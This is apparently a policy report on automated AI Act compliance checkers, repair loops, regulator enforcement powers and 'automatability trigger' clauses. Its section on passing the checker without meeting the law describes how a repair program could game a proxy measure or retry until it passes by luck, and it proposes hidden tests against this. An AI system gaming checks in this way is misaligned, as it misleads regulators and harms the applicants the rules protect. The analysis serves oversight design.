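Some repairs work only in combination. Correcting a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. The data would pass a check, but the ranking software would keep making the same mistakes until the company retrained it.

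Machine unlearning aims to remove learned information from a model without the cost of full retraining. Ideally, the result is indistinguishable from a model that never saw the data. Training such a model for comparison may cost too much when the model is large, so testers try to draw out the information instead. If they fail, the information may be gone, or they may have asked the wrong questions. Marino and Lane warn that unlearning used to reduce bias can lower accuracy.

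The usual method of privacy-preserving training is differential privacy, which caps each record's influence on the model and adds random noise. Its basic form guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the company chooses ε. That limit is about 2.7 when ε is 1, but almost 3,000 when ε is 8, which is a very weak guarantee. A checker therefore needs the value of ε, not just a statement that the company used differential privacy.

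Rewriting documents takes the least work of any repair and is the easiest to misuse. If the file lists 97% accuracy and the software achieves 95%, changing the figure corrects the file, but someone must still decide whether 95% is enough.

A repair also changes the system, and an unplanned repair may count as a substantial modification. Marino and Lane want repaired systems to go into use without waiting for a person to test them, because more harm can occur during a delay. Under the Act, this seems realistic mainly for repairs whose nature and limits the provider has already assessed.

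A repair program also needs a measure of progress. It can try to improve the ranking software's score for sensitivity to CV layout, but there is no such score for the quality of recruiters' oversight until someone decides what to measure.

### A fairer ranking that makes more mistakes

Suppose 800 people under 50 and 200 older people apply. The software shortlists half of the younger applicants but only 30% of the older ones. The company retrains the model to narrow the gap and tests both versions on the same applications, using past recruiters' decisions to determine who was qualified.

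| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants shortlisted | 400 of 800 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Older applicants shortlisted | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Older group's rate divided by younger group's | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Qualified people rejected | 70 | 65 |
| Unqualified people shortlisted | 50 | 65 |
| Correct decisions | 88% | 87% |

The repair shortlists five more qualified people over 50, but also 15 more unqualified ones. If the company requires a ratio of at least 0.80 and an accuracy of at least 88%, neither version passes. A repair program could try many more versions without finding one that does.

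Marino and Lane propose that the program abandon a repair when its side effects exceed limits set by the developer. This leaves the decision to the provider, which fits Article 9 because the provider must judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. But the employer pays for the extra interviews and the rejections affect applicants, so the provider should at least consult employers and people who represent applicants. Someone with the authority to answer for the limits should set them and record the reasons before the program starts.

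Other laws may narrow the choice. Under EU equality law, a practice that puts older applicants at a particular disadvantage needs an objective justification, and one percentage point of accuracy may not be enough.

The accuracy figures may also be misleading. If past recruiters wrongly rejected older people, the test counts some of the repaired model's good decisions as mistakes. The company could ask new recruiters to judge a sample of the applications without seeing the applicants' ages. The repaired model might be as accurate as the original when tested against their decisions.

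### Passing the checker without meeting the law

A program that repairs a system until it passes optimises for the checker's measure, which is only a stand-in for the law. In the example, the program could also reach a ratio of 0.80 by shortlisting 300 younger applicants instead of 400. Their rate would fall to 37.5%, and the system would pass without shortlisting any more older applicants. Or the program could add 20 older applicants at the bottom of the list, where recruiters seldom look.

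Repeated attempts can also succeed by luck. Suppose the CV-layout test has a pass mark of 95%, and the software's true rate is 94%. With 1,000 newly drawn CVs, the software has about a 10% chance of passing. If the program makes ten useless changes and tests each version on new CVs, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. If it reuses the same CVs instead, the program may learn to handle only those 1,000.

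Marino and Lane are more concerned that the program will keep failing and never stop trying. They suggest detecting such loops and pausing the AI system if necessary. Limiting the number of attempts would help with both problems. The company should also record every failed attempt, because a pass after many failures is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first try.

### Separate, hidden tests

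The main defence is a second test that the repair program has no access to. The program uses an ordinary checker, which gives detailed results. When a version passes that check, someone else runs the hidden test on different CVs. The software with a true rate of 94% would again have only about a 10% chance of passing, however many attempts it took to get through the first test.

The hidden test gives less protection each time the company takes it. If the company may take it ten times, the chance of a lucky pass returns to 65%. Each result also reveals a little about what the test contains. The tester should therefore limit the number of attempts, replace the questions regularly and return only a pass or a fail. A repair program needs more detail, such as which dataset is at fault and which legal provision it breaches, but it can get this from the ordinary checker.

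Marino and Lane suggest that the developer could run the repairs while an auditor or regulator runs the checks. This arrangement would suit a hidden test, because a company that assesses itself has little reason to keep the test secret from its own engineers. But it would add cost and delay, and a company that failed would find it hard to challenge a test it could not see. An independent expert could review the test on the company's behalf.

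Testing on new CVs is not enough if the hidden test uses the same measure, because a version that reached the 0.80 ratio by rejecting younger people would pass again. The second test should measure something closer to the purpose of the rule, such as how many qualified older applicants get an interview. It should also not depend on the same past hiring decisions, or both tests will share the bias in those decisions. For the ranking software, the tester could give experienced recruiters a random sample of rejected applications, without the rankings, and ask whom they would have interviewed.

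## How regulators could use automated checks

Before a regulator can run a hidden test, it needs legal access to the system and a way to choose which products to test. Under the EU AI Act, both depend on which authority is responsible for the product.

### Who enforces the Act

The Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes two kinds of national authority. Notifying authorities designate the notified bodies that assess some systems before release. Market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

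The responsible market surveillance authority depends on the product and its user, as European Commission's *Article 74* sets out.

| High-risk system | Usual market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| AI in a toy, lift or medical device | The authority that already supervises that product |
| AI that a bank uses to provide financial services | The national financial supervisor |
| AI for policing, border control or the courts | The data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions |
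| AI used by an EU institution | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| The applicant-ranking software | Whichever body each member state chooses |

In the last case, countries' choices differ widely. According to *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, Spain's draft law gives oversight of recruitment systems to a specialised AI agency. Italy's main authority is its cybersecurity agency, and Germany's draft law names the regulator of its telecoms and energy networks.

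### What an authority may demand

A provider must give the authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data it needs for its work. The authority can ask for remote access through a programming interface, so it could run its own checker on the provider's data without collecting files by hand.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons and show that it needs the code to assess the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. CMS considers even this power excessive in most cases, because code may be enormous, change continually and be too difficult for most authorities to interpret. Software that analyses code weakens the last objection. A record of inconclusive automated tests could help an authority justify its request.

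EU product law also lets authorities obtain products under a cover identity, and Article 74 allows them to do this remotely. An authority could pose as an employer, submit test CVs and see how the software ranks them. A provider that doesn't know it is dealing with an authority can't prepare a special version for the test.

### How the 2026 amendment changed the AI Office

The original Act already allowed the AI Office to supervise AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 75* explains that the amendment made the office exclusively responsible for most such systems, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus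 on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026).

The ranking company uses another developer's model, so it stays under national supervision. If OpenAI sold ranking software based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. The AI Office would also supervise a ranking tool built into LinkedIn, which the EU has designated as a very large platform.

Under *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, published on ai-act-law.eu, officials can enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal records. They can also order a company to explain its system and keep evidence, and can appoint outside experts and auditors. A company may ignore a simple request for information, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. If the request is made by formal decision, the company must answer.

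The AI Office can also end an investigation by making a company's promises binding. *Article 75b* lets it reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the company supplied incomplete or incorrect information. Monitoring software could help detect the first two, for example by repeating an agreed test after each update.

National authorities depend on the AI Office in two situations. If they suspect a company under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, they must send it the facts and wait up to four months to hear whether it will act. If they can't finish investigating a high-risk product because they lack information about its general-purpose model, the AI Office can enforce access and must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This second power could fill some of the gaps that no automated checker can fill alone when suppliers don't provide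 information.

### Are there really 2,000 authorities?

CMS takes its figure of about 2,000 market surveillance authorities from the Commission's lists of bodies that enforce EU product law, which cover 38 product categories. The lists include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. CMS adds 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, each with some powers under the Act.

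*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a much smaller number. Its September survey of the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway lists 72 bodies with specific responsibilities under the Act, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. About two-thirds of the countries divide enforcement among existing sectoral regulators.

The higher of the two counts is roughly how many bodies might encounter AI in a product they already supervise, though many rarely will. The lower is closer to the number now preparing to enforce the Act. Neither shows how many are ready to enforce it. The Future of Life Institute reported in June 2026 that only nine member states had designated both kinds of national authority, ten months after the deadline.

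Having even one authority per country is enough to cause disagreement. Suppose 27 authorities independently judge the same borderline product, and each has a 90% chance of giving the most common answer. The chance that all 27 give that answer is about 6%.

If all 27 authorities shared a checker, their findings would be more consistent, but they could all make the same error if it applied a rule incorrectly. The Act lets the Commission or another authority object when a country restricts a product, and the Commission then decides whether the measure is justified. That procedure can correct a false alarm but not a false pass, which leads to no restriction that anyone could object to. An authority that uses a different method may then be the only one to find the defect.

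### Scanning products for visible breaches

Authorities can use software to look for breaches that any visitor to a website could see. In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor used its own program, the Website Evidence Collector, to record the cookies and outside connections on ten EU institutions' websites. The Supervisor found data protection or security problems on seven of them.

The same office took a softer approach to the AI Act's bans. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) told members of the European Parliament that the office had asked EU institutions to look for prohibited practices, stop them and report back. The institutions reported none, which may be accurate but rests on their own assessments.

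Under the AI Act, a scanner could check whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine and whether generated images carry a machine-readable mark. Once the high-risk duties apply, it could also look for products that are advertised as ranking job applicants but are missing from the EU database. It could not check whether those products' training data were representative.

Scanning matters most where few people complain. Rejected job applicants, for example, may never learn that software ranked the applications. New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, tested how well this worked between July 2023 and June 2025. Three-quarters of test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals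 increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

A scan produces only leads. Suppose 200 of 10,000 chatbots break the disclosure rule. A scanner that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will report 180 real breaches and 490 false ones. Some of the false reports will be for chatbots that the law exempts from giving notice because they are obviously machines. Issuing fines for all 670 would be indefensible, but checking them by hand is much less work than checking all 10,000.

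### Sorting files for human review

Once an authority has collected technical files, software can extract the relevant passages, flag missing evidence and suggest which files to read first. Regulators in other fields have begun to do this. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration introduced Elsa, a language model that helps its staff review submissions and identify priorities for inspection.

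New York's experience shows how much an unaided review can miss. City staff examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality and methods of the bias audits, the independence of those who conducted them, and how companies published the results. DLA Piper reports that the city had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted its technology office on possible violations.

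The 17 were potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. The city also disputed that non-compliance was widespread. Even so, an automated checker could improve on a review like this one without matching an ideal assessor. A simple program could confirm that an audit was less than a year old, recalculate the ratios between groups and look for missing figures. It would have more trouble checking whether the auditor was independent, because that may depend on unpublished contracts.

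The sample also could not reveal employers that used hiring software but published no audit, because it came from research that had identified companies with published audits. The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding such employers without a complaint.

When software sorts files by how suspicious they look, a bad file that wrongly passes the checks goes to the bottom of the pile. If the authority read only the top-ranked files, it would not learn what the software had missed among the rest. Suppose it has 1,000 files and time to read 100. It could read the 70 that the software ranks as most suspicious and choose the other 30 at random from the rest. If a tenth of the remaining files had serious defects, the random group would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

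### Letting software decide

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the danger of letting software decide. From 2015, the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax records. If recipients didn't supply other evidence, the software estimated their fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income. Someone who had worked for only six months could therefore appear to have earned money while unemployed, and had to disprove the resulting debt. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method.

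The arithmetic was correct, but average income was a poor substitute for the information the law required. A similar error could affect the ranking company if an authority treated a low score on a public benchmark as proof that its system was not robust enough.

Software is better suited to deciding formal faults, such as a missing CE marking or database entry, because these have clear answers and a company can correct a mistaken finding by sending the item reported missing. Automatic decisions are unsuitable for judging whether an error rate is "appropriate", for the same reasons that experts disagreed over technical documentation.

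### Micklitz and Sartor's argument

*Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) makes the most developed case for using AI to enforce the Act. It starts from the problem that many national authorities lack staff and expertise. EU law treats member states as equally able to enforce the rules, although a few have far greater capacity than the rest. The Commission can demand adequate resources but has few practical ways to secure them. Micklitz and Sartor argue that enforcement would become more effective and more equal if every authority had good tools.

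They identify five uses for these tools:

- testing systems for accuracy, fairness and risk
- preparing documents and extracting information from them
- supporting communication among companies and authorities, including explanations of individual decisions
- comparing the facts with legal requirements
- detecting particular violations, such as generated text that copies a protected work

One proposal is to compare facts with the law using both written rules and machine learning. The rules would cover matters such as numerical benchmarks and missing documents. A model trained on earlier cases would find products similar to those authorities had already found unlawful. One country may have too few cases to train a model, so authorities in different countries could pool theirs.

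Their main precedent is Claudette, which they helped to develop. It looks for unfair clauses in online contracts and privacy policies. Legal experts first labelled clauses as fair, potentially unfair or unfair, and the software learned from those examples to classify new ones. The "potentially unfair" category is useful for enforcement because the software can refer doubtful clauses to a person.

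Micklitz and Sartor acknowledge that AI systems are harder to assess. Claudette can analyze a company's promises about personal data but can't determine whether the company keeps those promises. It also works on public texts, and because technical files are mostly confidential, consumer groups could not check them in the same way.

Micklitz and Sartor attach several conditions to their proposal. People must carefully check the output of language models. Authorities must investigate whether a company's documents are truthful, and must not depend on technology from the companies they supervise. Public institutions should support the tools and make them available to private groups as well as regulators. Statistical measures of fairness can supply evidence, but Micklitz and Sartor do not think these measures can settle what is fair.

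The argument is persuasive about the need for help, but it does not measure how much AI would help. No cases have yet been decided under Articles 9 to 15, so a model has none to learn from. Tools may also equalise authorities less than Micklitz and Sartor hope. If a scanner finds 200 suspicious products and each takes ten working days to investigate, an authority will need about nine people for a year. A large authority could manage that, but one with three officials would be unable to investigate most of the products.

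### Reasons, appeals and secrets

A company can contest a finding only if it knows the grounds. *Article 75c* requires the AI Office to send preliminary findings before it declares a breach, and to explain what it wants the company to do. A compliance score of 2 out of 5 would not meet that standard. A useful checker would name the provision, quote the passage or test result that conflicts with it, and identify any missing fact. An official could then verify each step and adopt or reject the reasoning.

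The company also needs time to reply, because software can produce a thousand findings overnight and a small company may need weeks to repeat one test. For general-purpose models, the regulation reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) requires the Commission to allow at least 21 days. An earlier draft set the minimum at 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

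A company fined by the AI Office can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75d AI Act Safeguards and further specification* gives the company access to the case file but excludes the AI Office's internal documents. If the office treated an automated checker's settings, instructions or earlier contradictory results as internal, the company might be unable to show that the checker's finding was unreliable. The safest rule would require the office to disclose the version, inputs and full output of any checker whose finding supports a penalty.

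Full disclosure would spoil a hidden test. Under the procedure for general-purpose models, the Commission can show unredacted evidence to a small number of outside lawyers and technical experts who act for the company but may not pass it on. National authorities could avoid the problem by using the same arrangement for the ranking software. It would cost the company money, which would burden a small provider more than a frontier developer (a company that builds the most advanced models).

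Confidentiality also limits which checker an authority can use. The ranking company's files contain trade secrets and applicants' personal data, which could be exposed if the authority uploaded them to a commercial chatbot. The AI Office could also end up investigating a developer with that developer's own model. An authority can avoid these problems by running an open model on its own computers. When the Commission tests a general-purpose model on the developer's systems, it can order the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission is testing.

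Responsibility for errors must stay with the authority. A supplier may owe it compensation for faulty software, but the company facing a ban needs an official who can correct the decision. An overloaded official may sign everything, so requiring a signature is not enough. The authority should limit how many cases each official handles and record how often officials overrule the software. If they never do, either the software is very accurate or officials are not checking its results. Legislators would have to decide separately whether an approved checker should also protect a company that relied on it.

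### Evaluators inside the laboratories

While regulators consider automated checks, frontier developers have started to give human evaluators more access. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI models, had already tested some models before release. In October and November 2026, developers began to embed outside evaluators, who can examine a company's internal work as well as its finished models.

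People with this kind of access can discover that a question is missing from the test. They can ask engineers why they abandoned an evaluation, compare a public statement with internal results, or notice that staff routinely bypass a safeguard. An automated check covers only the records that someone has chosen to supply. If the company never recorded a problem, or recorded it somewhere the check does not cover, the company may still pass.

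Suppose a developer's risk report describes a danger as minor, but the developer's unpublished test results suggest that the danger is growing quickly. A checker could confirm that the report discusses the danger, but it would need the unpublished results to find the understatement, and someone would first have to know that those results existed.

When evaluators need a developer's agreement to get access, the developer can negotiate what they see and publish. If a published report leaves out the most important evidence, outsiders have to trust the evaluators' judgement. Embedded evaluators may also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, which is a common criticism of bank examiners.

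When the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it can demand the source code, the model's parameters and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but in judging their independence it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This may make it hardest for the organisations that know the developers best to qualify.

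A few people inside one company can investigate questions that nobody thought to automate, but regulators could not place a team in every company that sells recruitment software. For such products, regulators could use scans and automated file reviews to choose a few companies for inspection, and let the inspectors decide what to ask when they arrive.

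## Laws designed around cheap automated compliance

Companies and regulators will use automated checkers under laws that legislators wrote with human assessors in mind. If checkers make compliance much cheaper, legislators could delay a rule until a tool for complying with it exists, or give legal credit to companies that use an approved tool.

In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Georgetown University law professor Ohm (2025) expects AI to make compliance so cheap that legislators should treat most regulations as imposing "no compliance burden whatsoever". Legislators could still reject a rule as unnecessary or badly aimed, but not because of the paperwork.

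O'Keefe and Frazier claim only that AI will reduce compliance costs in some cases, and they expect more costs to remain than Ohm does. They also worry about timing, because a rule that takes effect today imposes today's costs even if AI would make compliance cheap in three years. One of them generally favours significant AI regulation, and the other prefers a more hands-off approach.

### How close to zero?

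Ohm argues that most compliance work is a simpler kind of legal work. In experiments, law students who used AI for typical legal tasks worked faster and usually better, so AI should be at least as useful for compliance. For the EU AI Act, Ohm says language models can summarise the law, draft technical documentation, analyse training data and write instructions for deployers. They can also help with cybersecurity, although companies will still need human experts for that.

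This supports the claim that AI can help with every duty, but not the claim that the cost will almost disappear. In the Governance-as-Code audit, people would still have had 14 hours of review to do even if the software had been free and instant.

Ohm's definition of the compliance burden also leaves out the changes in products and behaviour that a law demands, which may be the largest expense. It includes paperwork, due diligence and legal interpretation. If a law banned facial recognition, for example, the police would have to dismantle their systems and find other ways to investigate, and Ohm would count neither as a compliance burden. A law could therefore have almost no compliance burden in Ohm's sense and still be very expensive.

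Some sceptics think language models make too many mistakes for this work. Ohm replies that if AI can't handle fairly routine compliance, it is unreliable enough to need strict regulation. That may be a good reason to regulate AI, but it means giving up the claim that regulation will be cheap.

### What software could do, and what would still cost money

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to take over many tasks that people do on computers. Some are technical, such as running safety tests, attacking another model to find its weaknesses and monitoring for incidents. Others are office work, such as following changes in the law, revising internal procedures, filing reports, training staff and corresponding with regulators.

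The table combines the costs that they and Ohm expect to remain.

| Remaining cost | Example | Why automation may not remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Required human input | People must try to make a model misbehave, or a board must review its risks | The rule calls for people |
| Physical work | Guards protect a data centre | An AI agent works only on computers |
| Fixed waiting period | A developer must wait six months before releasing a model's parameters | Faster work doesn't shorten the wait |
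| Changing the product | The ranking company must replace biased training data | The company still needs the new data |
| Lost opportunities | A rule keeps a profitable product off the market | The company loses the sales however cheap the paperwork is |
| Unclear wording | Accuracy must be "appropriate" | Someone with authority has to settle what the word means |

AI might reduce some of these costs if legislators changed the rules. In the podcast discussion *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), O'Keefe suggests that researchers with AI tools might learn as much about a model in three months as they now do in six. A shorter waiting period could then give the same protection.

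Legislators may also have a reason to prefer duties that software can perform. Preferring them would be a mistake if a required report replaced a human test that found more defects. Ohm warns that legislators who rely on software to follow their rules may write laws too complex for people to understand.

### The automatability trigger

An automatability trigger is a clause that brings a rule into force only once AI can carry out the compliance work cheaply. O'Keefe and Frazier present it as a compromise between people who fear premature regulation and people who fear that regulation will never come, since it delays the rule but commits to it in law. Clauses that delay a law until a specified event, sometimes called sunrise clauses, already exist. Frazier mentions privacy rules that take effect only after the state has set up an agency and hired its staff.

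AI laws more often limit costs with a compute threshold, which exempts models that took less than a certain amount of calculation to train. California's SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, an amount that cost roughly $100 million in 2023. A threshold keeps the burden on companies that can afford it, but doesn't make compliance cheaper for them. It also becomes less reliable as computing gets cheaper and as models improve by calculating for longer before they answer.

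O'Keefe and Frazier illustrate the trigger with an imaginary US law against exporting the parameters of dangerous models without permission. The law covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and that help people without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. The help must raise their chance of success by 50%, or halve the cost, compared with using the internet alone. Experts now measure this help largely by hand, and a small developer may be unable to afford their work.

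The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system existed that:

- can decide whether the law covers a model
- wrongly flags at most 1% of the models that the law does not cover, and misses at most 1% of those that it does
- is available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation
- produces a summary that a person can easily read and review

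The numbers are placeholders for legislators to change. Some of the wording would also need work. For example, if an untrained person has a 2% chance of success, a 50% increase could mean a rise to 3% or to 52%.

### What a 1% error rate means when dangerous models are rare

Suppose the law covers 50 of 10,000 models, and the tool only just meets the accuracy condition. On average, its results would be:

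| | Law covers the model | Law does not cover it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49.5 | 99.5 | 149 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,850.5 | 9,851 |

Two in three flags would be wrong, because even 1% of a very large group is more than 99% of a very small one. That is tolerable if a flag only leads to a closer examination. In O'Keefe's hypothetical example, a manual evaluation costs $1 million. Screening all 10,000 models at $10,000 each would cost $100 million, and manually evaluating the 149 flagged models would add $149 million, compared with $10 billion to evaluate every model manually.

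If a flag led automatically to a fine or an export ban, the law would penalise about 100 lawful models to catch 50 dangerous ones, which would not be tolerable. A second examination before any penalty would still leave the question of who pays for it. If the developers of the 100 lawful models paid, each would spend a hundred times the $10,000 limit meant to protect them.

The share of wrong flags would fall sharply if the tool tested fewer harmless models. A developer can usually show from its computing bills whether a model cost more than $10 million to train. If the tool tested only models above that threshold, and there were 500 of them, including all 50 dangerous ones, it would wrongly flag 4.5 models on average, and one flag in 12 would be wrong.

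A tool with a 1% miss rate also has about a 40% chance of missing at least one of the 50 models, if its errors are independent. For a law meant to prevent an engineered pandemic, one miss could matter far more than 100 false alarms, so legislators might accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses instead of setting the same limit for both.

It would also be hard to prove that a tool met the 1% limit. To be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of dangerous models, testers would need to see it catch about 300 without a miss. If only 50 existed, a perfect record would show only that the miss rate was below about 6%. It would be reckless to build another 250 models that help people engineer pathogens just to improve the estimate. The sample clause leaves the standard of proof to the secretary's "reasonable discretion".

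O'Keefe and Frazier point out that the tool could itself be dangerous. Someone could train a model to engineer pathogens by rewarding it whenever the tool reported an improvement. The condition that every affected company can use the tool makes this misuse harder to prevent.

### What the price limit covers

O'Keefe and Frazier intend triggers to cap compliance costs for every regulated company, but their sample clause caps only the cost of finding out whether the law applies. If the law applies, the developer must obtain permission or give up the export, which could cost a company whose business depends on publishing its models far more than any evaluation. The cap also applies to each evaluation separately, so a developer that had to test a new version every two weeks could pay $260,000 a year.

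The clause also requires only one price check, before the law takes effect. The law would remain in force even if the only supplier later charged $100,000. Legislators could let companies postpone the duty whenever no tool met the conditions, but a supplier's failure would then suspend a safety rule.

A trigger works best for rules with clear right answers, such as the logging duty. When experts disagree about the right answer, as they do about "appropriate" accuracy, nobody could establish whether a tool's error rate was below 1%.

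### What if the risks arrive first?

The main objection to a trigger is that AI could cause serious harm before anyone builds a cheap compliance tool. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that this could happen. They reply that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, an argument they make most fully in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026). They limit the argument to risks that grow with a model's general abilities.

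That limit excludes many of the harms that existing laws address. A simple ranking model can discriminate against older applicants, and Frazier notes that a chatbot designed to influence young users needs little computing power. The reply is also uncertain for the pathogen law, because a model may be able to give dangerous help before any tool can measure it accurately. The tool has to recognise all the important routes to a pathogen, even though a model needs to succeed at only one.

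Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed them on the podcast, asked why legislators shouldn't set a date and leave companies to find a way to comply. Environmental regulators have sometimes set emission limits for cars before the technology to meet them existed. Frazier agreed that a trigger favours delay, but expected the tools to arrive soon. Frazier also suggested a backstop, under which the law would take effect after 18 months or three years even without a tool. This would prevent indefinite delay but give up the guarantee of cheap compliance.

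O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that nothing in their sample clause requires the secretary to make the determination, so a government opposed to regulation could keep the law from taking effect even after a suitable tool existed. A backstop would also fix this weakness. A deadline for the decision, or a right to challenge inaction in court, might help too.

AI companies may have little reason to build a tool that would bring a law into force against them. O'Keefe replies that agreeing with each other not to build one would probably break antitrust law, and that other companies could build it on open models. Frazier adds that governments could buy it. These are reasonable answers, but an independent supplier would still need access to the models it tests, and it might have few customers until the law took effect. A government contract signed in advance would address the lack of early customers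 better than the prospect of future sales.

Cheaper compliance may not end opposition to regulation. Rozenshtein pointed out that the largest companies can easily afford paperwork and may object to what a rule makes them do. O'Keefe would welcome that objection, because legislators could then debate whether a rule's protection is worth its restrictions.

### The EU considered a readiness trigger

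No bill appears to contain an automatability trigger yet. O'Keefe said in February 2026 that Congress should not copy the sample clause yet because the idea needed more work. The closest precedent is the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to start the AI Act's high-risk duties only after the Commission had confirmed that standards, guidelines or other support were available. That trigger did not depend on whether software could do the compliance work.

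Under the proposal, the duties would have applied six months after confirmation for Annex III systems, such as the ranking software, and 12 months after for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that, even without confirmation, the duties would have started no later than set dates. SME United, which represents smaller companies, wanted the start date linked to standards. The technology industry group CCIA Europe supported a delay but wanted fixed dates. The EU's data protection authorities warned against making the main duties depend too much on when standards arrived, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

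The European Parliament chose fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty". The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that members adopted this position by 569 votes to 45. The final regulation, published by the Council of the EU (2026), kept the proposal's latest dates and dropped the trigger. The ranking company can now plan for a known date, but the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators postpone the duties a second time.

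An automatability trigger would be harder to plan for than the version the EU rejected. The Commission can see how far work on a standard has progressed, but nobody can be sure when an AI tool will reach a 1% error rate.

### Approved tools as evidence of compliance

Once regulators can identify a reliable tool, O'Keefe and Frazier suggest rewarding companies that use it properly. The reward could be fewer or less intrusive inspections, or a presumption of compliance that an authority could overturn with evidence. A law could go further and treat use of the tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care. A person harmed by the ranking software then could not sue for negligence, even with proof that the tool had been wrong. The rebuttable presumption is safer, although applicants would still struggle to get the evidence to challenge it.

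Any such reward makes manipulation more attractive. When Rozenshtein asked whether companies would learn to satisfy the tool and ignore the purpose of the law, Frazier replied that the tool would only do existing compliance work and would not necessarily earn them any relief. That answer conflicts with the proposal for approved tools, which offers such relief. O'Keefe conceded that AI might exploit weak measures more aggressively than people do, and left it to legislators to choose better ones. Under the paper's proposal, companies that mislead the tool or give it incomplete information would get no protection, but an authority would first have to find out.

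Fewer inspections would make that discovery less likely. Suppose 1,000 companies use an approved tool and ten of them get a false pass. An authority that inspected 200 of the companies at random would expect to find two of the ten. If it inspected only 50, it would probably find none. The authority could use the other 150 inspections for companies that don't use the tool, but it should still inspect enough of the tool's users at random to learn whether the tool works.

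O'Keefe and Frazier also worry that a few suppliers could charge high prices, and suggest approving tools only when there are several. More suppliers would reduce the damage from a flaw in any one tool, but a company could then choose the most lenient tool. The authority would need to test all the tools on the same hidden cases and withdraw approval from any that passed too many non-compliant systems.

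O'Keefe and Frazier cite the AI Act's codes of practice, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance, as evidence that such a reward is possible. But under the Council of the EU's text, these codes do not give a presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards are the closer comparison because they do. A standard's wording stays the same until it is revised, whereas a supplier could update a tool overnight and change how it judges systems. Approval should therefore apply to a particular version of the tool, and the presumption should cover only the product and use that the tool examined.

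## What a research programme would have to deliver

Nobody has yet built a tool that checks a whole AI product against the law, repairs what is wrong and then checks it again. Marino and Lane set out what such a system would need to do. They divide it into an Inspector, which is a checker that diagnoses breaches, and a Mechanic, which is software that repairs them. The two work in a loop:

1. The Inspector runs on a schedule and examines information about the whole AI system.
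2. If it finds no breach, the loop ends until the next scheduled run.
3. If it finds one, it sends a diagnosis to the Mechanic.
4. The Mechanic changes the data, model, code or documents.
5. The Inspector checks the changed system, and the loop goes back to step 2.

A controlling program manages the schedule and looks for endless loops. If it finds one, it may pause the AI system. Each part would also be useful alone. An Inspector could alert human engineers, and a Mechanic could repair faults that a human assessor had found.

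### The design goals

| Part | Goals |
|---|---|
| Information for the Inspector | Complete, current, and attestable when it comes from an untrusted source |
| The Inspector's judgement | Accurate, with few false passes above all and few false alarms, and finished before the system changes again |
| The diagnosis | Detailed enough for the Mechanic to start work without repeating the inspection |
| The Mechanic's tools | Able to repair every kind of breach from the diagnosis it receives |
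| The Mechanic's choices | Losses in cost and performance kept within limits that the developer sets |
| The repaired system | Compliant after few attempts, small enough for the available hardware, and ready for automatic release |

Marino and Lane attach no numbers to these goals, so a research programme would have to decide how accurate or fast is enough. Some of the goals also conflict. An Inspector that reads every dataset, log and line of code will take longer than one that reads a summary. Marino and Lane accept that an Inspector as slow as a human assessor would lose much of its advantage.

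### Why "non-compliant" is not enough

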